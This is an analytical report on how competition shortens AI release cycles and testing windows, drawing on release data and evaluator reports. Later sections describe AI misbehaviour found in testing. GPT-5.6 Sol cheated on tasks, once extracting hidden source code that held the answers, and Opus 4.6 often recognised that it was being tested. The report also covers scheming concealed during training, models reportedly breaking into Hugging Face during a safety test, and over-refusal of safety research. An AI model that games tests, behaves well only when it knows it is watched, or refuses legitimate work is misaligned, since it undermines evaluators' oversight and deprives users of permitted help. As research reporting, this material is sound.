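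Under Mozilla's six-week schedule, each version still took at least 18 weeks to reach the public. It first spent six weeks in each of three channels. About 100,000 people used the first channel, where developers added new features, 1 million used the second and 10 million used the third. The version then went to the general public, more than 100 million people. Testers had each version for 12 weeks after it left the first channel, twice the interval between releases. Mozilla could still release every six weeks because it had several versions in progress at once.

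This system also weakened one of the usual reasons to rush. If a feature wasn't ready, developers switched it off and put it in the next version, six weeks later. Under the old schedule, a feature that missed its date could wait a year, so developers had a strong reason to squeeze in unfinished work. Smaller releases also have fewer changes to check when something breaks, and the fix can go out with the next version. After its first on-time six-week release, Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases improve quality, but the crash data support only the weaker claim that they need not produce more bugs. Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues (2013), in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, point out that rapid releases also leave less time to test and fix each version.

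Firefox is a single case, and Mozilla changed other things at the same time. More developers worked on each version, for instance, and Mozilla stopped supporting several old versions in parallel. Khomh and colleagues therefore can't attribute every difference to the schedule. They conclude that a company needs a stable process and a lot of automation to release quickly. Mozilla had thousands of automated tests that ran on every change to the code.

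### What AI experts expect

Experts on AI risk are more worried about competition than these findings alone would justify. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks covered was "competitive dynamics", defined as an AI race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

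The experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as before. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk.

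These numbers are opinions, and nobody has measured the effect they describe. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven record in forecasting do. The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out a model that then helped someone build a weapon, an expert could count the same disaster under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The survey never specified the practical measures, so its results don't identify a policy that would achieve the fall to 7%.

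### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

Of the evidence here, the experiment is the furthest from a real AI company. Its players were individuals playing for a few pounds, while a company decides through managers, engineers and lawyers and has a reputation to protect. More importantly, an unsafe player could harm only themselves, while an unsafe AI model can also harm outsiders, which could make its developer less careful than the players were. But people who will gamble with their own winnings may hesitate to endanger strangers, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger. The players' copying of their rivals is easier to imagine among AI companies, since they can see when a competitor launches a model. Copying could also favour safety, because players were more likely to return to safe development after a rival had played safe. But AI companies, unlike the players,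 can't see everything a rival does, including how thoroughly it tested its model.

The protein study is more informative because it concerns professionals with careers at stake. Hill and Stein expect similar results wherever people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a heavy penalty and extra time reliably improves the work. AI developers seem to meet the first two conditions. The penalty doesn't have to be enormous to make people hurry. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), an earlier paper on the same field, Hill and Stein found that the losers of a race got less attention than the winners but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists hurried anyway. Competition could therefore affect AI companies even if, unlike in the single-prize models, the market has room for several of them.

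The third condition is less certain for AI. An extra month of work usually improves a protein structure, but an extra month before launch makes a model safer only if the company uses it for testing and acts on the results. Nobody can yet repeat the study on AI releases, because AI models have no safety scores equivalent to the archive's scores for protein structures. The harm from publishing a poor structure is also mostly other scientists' wasted money, which later work can make up for, while some harms from AI would be permanent.

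Structural biologists also avoided races in the early days. If one lab had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it solve the structure. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and labs now keep their projects secret. Frontier AI developers are far fewer than biology labs, which should make restraint easier to maintain, but they have much more money at stake.

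Firefox is the closest commercial parallel to AI, because Mozilla sped up its releases under pressure from a competitor. The comparison works best for small updates to closed models, which a developer can test on a limited group, release gradually and replace if something goes wrong. Staged access to a new model resembles Mozilla's release channels if early users have enough time to test it and report what they find.

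The browser developers' approach works less well for a model that comes from a new training run. A browser developer can switch off an unfinished feature, but an AI developer cannot so cleanly remove an ability a model has picked up in training, and has to rely on further training, filters or restricted access. Browsers also report crashes automatically, whereas an AI developer could release many versions of a model without learning that it helps people make weapons. And if the model is open-weight, the next release doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

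## Have AI release cycles become shorter?

People who have listed AI model launches and measured the days between them agree that Anthropic and OpenAI release models more often than they did in 2024. They disagree about how much more often, and about whether other developers have sped up at all. AI developers changed their pace gradually, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison like the one researchers could make when Mozilla switched its browser to six-week releases.

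In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 from January to mid-July 2026. Segreto advises against extrapolating this trend to a new flagship every day by about 2029, mainly because the figures pool several companies.

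### How pooling shortens the gap

The average time between model releases across an industry is roughly the length of the period divided by the number of releases, so it shrinks whenever another company starts releasing models. If five developers each release a model every 60 days, a new model comes out every 12 days on average. With ten such developers, one comes out every 6 days, although each developer still takes 60 days. A regulator that has to examine every model would have twice as much work because there are more developers, not because release cycles are shorter.

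The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) counted at least 28 flagship releases from ten Chinese developers and 14 from Anthropic and OpenAI between January and 22 September 2026, or about one every six days. The average Chinese developer released a flagship about every 95 days.

The fall in the pooled gap, which Segreto calls "largely a composition effect", also seems to reflect faster releases by individual companies. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35. The whole group's annualized rate rose from about 13 releases in 2024 to 46 in 2026, and these two companies accounted for half of that increase, going from about 7 to 23. The other half came from the remaining five developers, some of which had barely started releasing frontier models in 2024.

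### What counts as a release

Even for a single company, the interval between releases depends heavily on which ones a source counts. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) includes only flagship models and major new versions, and its yearly rates imply intervals about twice as long as Segreto's.

| Count | Period | Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | January to mid-July 2026 | Flagship text and reasoning models; a family launched on one day counts once | 29 days | 35 days |
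| Xinzhiyuan | January to 22 September 2026 | "Flagship" models, not defined further | 33 days | 44 days |
| SwiftAlerts | Year to June 2026 | Flagship models and major new versions | 61 days | 73 days |

Segreto's figures for Anthropic are consistent with a separate list from the research group Epoch AI, which publishes release dates for well over a hundred models. Epoch AI's dates give average gaps of 118, 55 and 29 days for the same three periods, although the 2024 figure is an average of only two gaps.

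Part of the fall also comes from the way Anthropic launches its models. It sells Claude in several sizes, with Haiku the smallest and Opus larger than Sonnet. In May 2025 it launched Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, which Segreto counts as one release. That autumn it launched Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 separately over eight weeks, which counts as three. Staggered launches shorten the average gap between releases even if the company builds no more models than before. They may matter less to a regulator, who would have three models to test either way.

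Following a single product line avoids this problem. Epoch AI's table gives these dates and scores for Opus. The score combines results from many tests of ability into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous Opus | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | +1.4 |
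| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | +5.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | +5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | +1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | +1.8 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | +3.9 |

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. The first three gaps between releases average 86 days and the last four average 57, a drop of about a third, which is much smaller than in the pooled figures. The software company SoftwareSeni reports a steeper fall, from 26 weeks to 10, because it leaves out Opus 4.1 and counts the time from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 as one gap.

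The gaps between OpenAI's main releases have not shortened steadily since late 2025. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they were 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days, using Epoch AI's dates up to GPT-5.6. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.6 to 9 July, but *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) reported its introduction on 26 June. With the earlier date, the last two gaps become 64 and 69 days, which means OpenAI slowed down slightly instead of speeding up. The GPT-6 Astra date is also imprecise, because OpenAI released the model in phases from 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

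SwiftAlerts found that only two of five developers were accelerating. Since 2023, Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly release rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate. Google's rate had been flat until a burst in spring 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had stopped releasing frontier models. The finding about Meta is wrong, because SwiftAlerts, like Segreto, gives Llama 4, from April 2025, as Meta's last frontier model, but Epoch AI lists a new series, Muse Spark, which began on 8 April 2026. Meta updated it on 9 July, on 5 August and at the start of September, after gaps of 92, 27 and 28 days, so by the autumn Meta was speeding up too.

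Google's releases show why flagship models and cheaper variants need separate counts. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its line of larger models, 13 weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, which SoftwareSeni cites as evidence of a faster pace. But Epoch AI's table lists no newer Pro model by mid-August, 25 weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over the summer, Google instead updated Flash, its faster and cheaper line, at intervals of 63, 23 and then 20 days.

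Broad counts that include such variants show little acceleration in 2026. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tunguz counts about 20 models a month from major developers, with no upward trend since November 2025. Keenable's machine-generated count of ten developers' models, *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), shows a release every 4.3 days in 2025 and about every 3.9 days in the first seven months of 2026. Over the same period, Segreto's gap between flagship releases fell from 14 days to 8. Developers may be releasing more flagships and fewer minor models, or people may have become more willing to call a model a flagship.

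### Does each release bring less?

More frequent releases would be easier for regulators to handle if each one changed less. Epoch AI finds that the best available score rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score has risen at a steady pace since they appeared, while the number of releases has grown.

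The average release therefore brings less progress than before. Dividing 14 points a year by Segreto's yearly release rate gives about 0.6 points per flagship in 2025 and 0.3 in 2026. But most flagships don't set a record, and the gains from those that do haven't shrunk. The seven record-setting models of 2025 added an average of 1.8 points each, as did the four that followed by June 2026. Records came only slightly faster, every 45 days in 2026 compared with every 51 days in 2025. In another article, Tunguz similarly estimates that the leading model keeps its place for 41 days on average.

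Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is often around 3 points in either direction, so the change from one release to the next is less certain than the trend over a year. Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, while GPT-5.2, released four weeks later, gained almost 4 points. A regulator therefore couldn't safely skip every release with a decimal version number.

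### Why releases come more often

The best-known sign that rivals affect each other's release dates is a week in September 2026. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarised a CNBC report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the Thursday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, but attributed part of the rush to people returning from their summer holidays.

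Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the AI start-up Farsight, said companies could learn about each other's plans through gossip, which spreads quickly, and by noticing when computing power becomes scarce at the few cloud providers they all use. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the timing. If four developers each released a model once a month on unrelated dates, all four releases would fall in the same calendar week about once every seven years.

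Busy weeks were already happening in September 2024, though, when Fortune (2024) described them as almost humdrum. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 had all just released models within days. In November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed 17 days later. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Google's launch "kicked off" this flurry.

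Nobody can train a frontier model in six days, so a rival's launch can only affect the release date of a model that is almost ready. If a company brings that launch forward by two weeks, the next interval becomes two weeks longer unless the company hurries its next model too. Clusters of launches are good evidence that developers watch each other, but they can't explain why Anthropic's average gap halved from one year to the next.

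Competition could have a lasting effect on release cycles if customers can easily switch developers. Segreto argues that a developer that slows down will lose revenue to its rivals within a quarter, but gives no figures. Some evidence suggests that switching is easy. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), several business leaders said their IT teams avoided long commitments to one model so that they could switch. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* finds that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models. Easy switching gives developers a reason to update often, but also to avoid a botched launch.

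Plans to go public are a weaker explanation for faster releases, because they could also give companies a reason to slow down. ITHome's summary links the especially fierce rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI to their plans to list on the stock market. But Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions the same plans as a possible reason for the companies to slow down and control their spending.

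Money for computing is a more straightforward cause. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that pays for answering customers' requests, but a company with more computing power can also train more models at once. Training has also become more efficient, which, like the increase in spending, can happen without a close competitor. By March 2026, software called FlashAttention-4 let developers use 71% of the theoretical capacity of one of Nvidia's leading chips, according to SwiftAlerts.

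Some of the change came from how developers schedule releases. Segreto notes that they used to save up improvements for a big annual launch and now release them in smaller batches, a switch each company can make only once. It's unclear how much of this switch was a response to rivals and how much came from improvements in post-training.

The newest proposed explanation for shorter release cycles is that AI helps to build its successors. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, suggested in June 2026 that if AI could improve itself even slightly, developers with such AI should release products faster, and that releases were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts counted releases to test this idea and found the pattern, but pointed out that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

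Evidence from inside the companies is more direct. Anthropic estimates, according to Xinzhiyuan, that Claude led less than 1% of its research and development in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. The independent evaluator METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

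METR's estimate is about how fast models improve, not how often a company releases them. AI-led research explains the pace of late 2026 better than that of earlier years, because Anthropic's average gap between releases had already halved between 2024 and 2025, before Claude led even 1% of the work. AI assistance with coding may have contributed to the earlier change.

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need a case in which competition changed while budgets, chips and research methods stayed the same. Researchers could use consortia as a comparison in structural biology, but every frontier AI developer has close rivals. The closest case came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's table, on 9 June and suspended access three days later, after the US government imposed export controls on it. The newsletter codingwithroby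 reports that the model was unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 during that time.

This could mean that OpenAI hurried to attract Anthropic's stranded customers, or equally that it kept to a date chosen months earlier. Even if competition matters, the suspension could have pushed OpenAI either way, since the loss of a strong rival offers new customers but also removes a reason to rush. Internal records could settle the matter. If they showed that companies regularly moved planned launches earlier after a rival's surprise announcement, and that the next model also came sooner, that would be strong evidence that competition shortens the cycle. A regulator with the power to demand documents could look for this pattern, but outsiders can see only the final dates.

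### The slower summer of 2026

In mid-August 2026, the race seemed to be easing. Siegler wrote on 19 August that the industry looked "sort of paused" at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI had held back models, and OpenAI had paused some development over safety concerns. Siegler also listed less flattering explanations: the companies might want to keep competitors from catching up, need to cut costs before going public, or have run out of computing power.

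Epoch AI's data partly confirm the lull. No model beat Fable 5's score between 9 June and 13 August, the longest wait for a new record since early 2025. But the pace of releases did not slow. Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek each launched a model in the first two weeks of August.

The crowded week in September came less than two weeks after Siegler's article, and OpenAI and Anthropic then both released new models on 22 September. A delay at the frontier may therefore not show up in a yearly average, even if it gives testers and officials several extra weeks with the models that worry them most. The summer's events also give little support to the idea that rivalry makes it impossible to hold a model back, although they can't show whether the companies would have waited longer without rivals.

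### From launch to widespread use

A new model affects most people only once they or their suppliers start using it. Software developers can adopt new models quickly. Vercel runs a service that passes requests from applications to many companies' models, and says more than 200,000 teams have used it. Vercel found that in July 2026, three in five of the service's larger users changed at least a quarter of their mix of models from the month before. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, using Vercel's data, that most traffic ran on models less than two months old.

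These teams switch models unusually readily, since the service is designed to make switching easy. Even among them, only a minority use a popular new model at first. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, led that month's launches, according to Vercel. In its first two weeks, 18.1% of paying teams used it, and about 40% of the teams that tried it in the first week did not return in the second.

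New models are also not always the most capable. Tunguz examined OpenRouter, a similar service, and found that models not close to the best available handled about 84% of the text processed by its leading models. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the volume, delivering about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Fable 5. OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from developers, which probably makes frontier models look less popular than they are.

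Some customers switch models because the developer is retiring the old one. Duke University (2026) told its staff and students to replace seven retiring OpenAI models in their applications by 23 July and two more by 10 August. Xinzhiyuan reported that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October, less than six months after its launch. Rapid adoption of a new model is weak evidence that customers wanted something new when it results partly from the developer's decision to retire the old model so quickly.

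In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI capabilities. Vercel's figures don't contradict this, because a company can replace the model behind a tool in an afternoon without changing who does which job. Regulators may have years to respond to harms that depend on such changes, such as the loss of jobs across a whole profession. They have much less time if a few malicious users can cause the harm, since those users need only access to the model.

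Rapid replacement creates a problem for organisations that check an AI tool once and then rely on it. Duke now offers an option called "duke-current", so that applications no longer have to name a specific model. Users don't have to update their software each time a model is retired, but the model behind an application can change even if nothing else in the application does.

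## How much time is left for safety testing

Outside evaluators who have disclosed how long they had with a new frontier model in 2025 or 2026 reported between three working days and about four weeks. Frequent releases needn't shorten the testing window if testers can work on several versions at once, as happened with Firefox. How much AI evaluators can do this depends on what their work involves.

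### What fills a testing window

Evaluators first choose their tests, adapting them or building new ones if the model would pass all the old ones. They run many tests more than once, because a model may fail at a task it completed an hour earlier. A low score can mean only that the testers haven't brought out an ability the model has, so they also try better tools, different instructions or extra training. Researchers call this elicitation. Then they check the results for broken tests and cheating. If the developer changes the model in the meantime, the evaluators have to repeat at least part of this work. If they find something dangerous, the developer has to retrain the model or add filters, and someone has to test whether the fix works.

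METR published the dates of one such evaluation, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in training. The next day it sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training could have taught the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI supplied another checkpoint on 7 November, answered the most important questions on 10 November and said on 11 November that the second checkpoint was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a first draft of its report on 14 November and published the report on 19 November. The evaluation took two weeks, but everything in the report except some results for the early checkpoint dates from after the warning.

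METR could redo the work so quickly because software did most of it. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. An automated monitor searched 385 of the model's attempts for cheating and flagged 27. Staff read those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. More computing power can speed up the attempts and the search, but it does little for steps that depend on people, such as waiting for a developer's answers, judging doubtful cases or inventing a new test.

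With one to three weeks for testing, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, because they rely on existing tests and usually have no time to design new ones or re-run those that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a bigger team might get more done in the same time. They also note that the developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that the testers have examined something different from what the public gets.

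### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the account, which came from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and discovered some worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 said the tests had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the change "reckless".

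The sources blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, another summary of the report, names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with. The sources' account is more direct evidence than release dates because they saw the testing, but they may not know why executives chose a particular date.

OpenAI replied that automated procedures had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The critics also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the version it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In its system card for o3 (a report on the model's tests and risks), OpenAI says it ran tests throughout training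 and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final automated round on the versions it planned to launch.

A final round of tests would catch many changes between a checkpoint and the final model, provided it covered the same dangers. OpenAI had also promised to check whether people could misuse its models, for instance to develop biological weapons, with methods that included fine-tuning. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only for older, less capable models, and a final round of tests doesn't answer that point. The o3 system card mentions custom training, such as to create a version that doesn't refuse requests. Testing such a version shows what the model already knows, but not necessarily what further training in biology could add.

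The contrast between six months and a few days also exaggerates how sudden the change was. In September 2024, METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for six days and could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. Some testers had longer with o3. METR reported working on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for three weeks, although OpenAI put it at 15 days. These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen, who had an AI model do the research and spot-checked the results. Even so, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as calling the time for o3 relatively short, and METR expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores.

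The most worrying detail in the report is that GPT-4's testers took two months to find some dangers, because a one-week test cannot find what takes two months to find. Later testers can look for the dangers that earlier ones discovered, often with the same tests, so they may find them much sooner. But they have no such head start on new kinds of danger.

### What evaluators disclose

By July 2026, complaints about testing time extended beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't give the number of testers or name the models, so it's hard to tell how common this is.

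Limits on access to a model can also reduce how much testing evaluators can do in the time they have. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer limits how much they can use it. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, or up to about 12 billion across the 385 attempts it searched for cheating. An evaluator that hits a usage cap has to run fewer attempts or give the model fewer tokens in each one to show what it can do.

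Testing costs are rising too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that most of these problems arise because developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the model (METR, 2026). METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about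 risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The table lists the safety testing times that evaluators or developers have stated for models from 2025 and 2026. The figures come from METR's reports, Anthropic's system cards and miclchen's list. SecureBio tests models for biological risks, and Apollo Research tests them for deception.

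| Model | Released | Evaluator | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from seven days before release |
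| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; testing time not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated |

Only METR's access to GPT-5 began early enough to meet the European standard of 20 business days. Testing times have been short, but they have not fallen steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week in February 2025 to three in August, then fell to two in November for a smaller upgrade. UK AISI's time with Claude rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

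The table also covers only disclosed cases, so it would omit a developer that gave outsiders no access, as well as one that gave them two months and didn't say so. The number of evaluations may matter more than their length. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of individual models, and the only entries for 2026 are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI had released 14 flagship models by 22 September that year, according to Xinzhiyuan. METR spent part of 2026 assessing whole companies instead, so the list understates its work, but most new models reached the public without a METR report.

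For now, the claim that testing windows are generally shrinking depends mostly on testers who spoke to the Financial Times and Axios. To check it, researchers would need to know when testers received a near-final version of each model, how many staff worked on the testing, and how many tests they ran. No developer publishes such a record.

### Late and missing system cards

Sometimes the public can't see any test results when a model comes out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, another name for a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

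A late card doesn't prove the tests were late, because a company can finish testing and be slow to write it up. OpenAI's reason is also defensible if a model adds no dangerous abilities to those already on the market. But both companies relied on labels they chose themselves. People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Google called it experimental, and without a card, outsiders had no way to check whether GPT-4.1 was as unremarkable as OpenAI thought.

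### When a short window is enough

Two evaluators had little time with Claude Opus 4.6 and got very different results. Anthropic's system card for the model includes a summary from each. UK AISI had three working days, which it used to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage and could compare the model's behaviour with that of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It tested an early version but later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final one.

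Apollo Research found nothing egregious in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6. However, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. UK AISI saw such remarks in only 2.3% of its tests, but the model could still often recognise a test. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5.

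Three days can therefore be enough to run existing tests and see whether a new model does worse than the last one, which is most of what a small update needs. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, partly because its score fitted the trend of earlier models. METR also extended the trend over the following six months and concluded that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours. If such a forecast is right, evaluators don't have to start again with every release and need a long window mainly when a model breaks the trend.

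Frequent releases can also bring fixes sooner. UK AISI had told Anthropic that the company's models refused many legitimate requests to help with safety research. Opus 4.5 refused 60% of such tasks in UK AISI's tests, and Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, refused 26%. These refusals were only a nuisance to researchers, but if testers found that a model could help someone make a weapon, a fix in the next version would come too late.

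Recent models have made even routine tests harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The last figure is far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. METR considered none of these estimates robust and relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of others.

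An extra week of running the same tests would not have solved that problem. METR needed tests that are harder to cheat on, which evaluators can build between releases. Automation and smaller steps between models are therefore a fair answer to the complaint about lost testing days only if evaluators have sound tests ready when a model arrives. Existing tests are becoming less useful. Axios reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators struggle to measure their abilities.

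### Danger before release

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is the wrong deadline for safety testing because a capable model with bad goals could already do damage during training or the developer's own tests. Release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", he wrote in a post that Axios quoted the week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

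METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case 18 months earlier. A developer can take a public model offline or stop its staff from using it, but someone could steal a trained model even if the developer stops training it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. On this view, a test in the last week before release comes after months of exposure, and even a window of 20 business days would start too late.

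Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine a model while the developer is still training it. They would look for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. A model might show such goals halfway through training and then learn to conceal them, so tests on an earlier checkpoint could catch what tests on the final version miss. Outsiders could also inspect the training data to see whether the developer had accidentally rewarded deception, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that repeatedly trains away suspicious reasoning may end up with a model whose reasoning only looks better.

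Apollo argues that starting assessments during training would not delay releases, because the two can run in parallel. Tests on a near-final model delay the launch for as long as they last. If Apollo is right, developers would have less reason to cut the earlier assessments short when a rival is close. But Apollo has the impression that safety work inside companies during development is already very rushed, so starting earlier doesn't guarantee more care.

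The proposal also has practical problems. Outsiders would see some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and no one knows how to test for scheming reliably, even with full access. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and it has a stake in the answer because it plans to do such assessments itself. It suggests starting with tests that developers run on their own checkpoints and with data from old training runs, which are less sensitive.

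Evaluators have begun to schedule some of their work independently of release dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed month. An assessment like this can cover models before release, and a rival's launch doesn't change its schedule. It is less useful for checking the version that customers will get.

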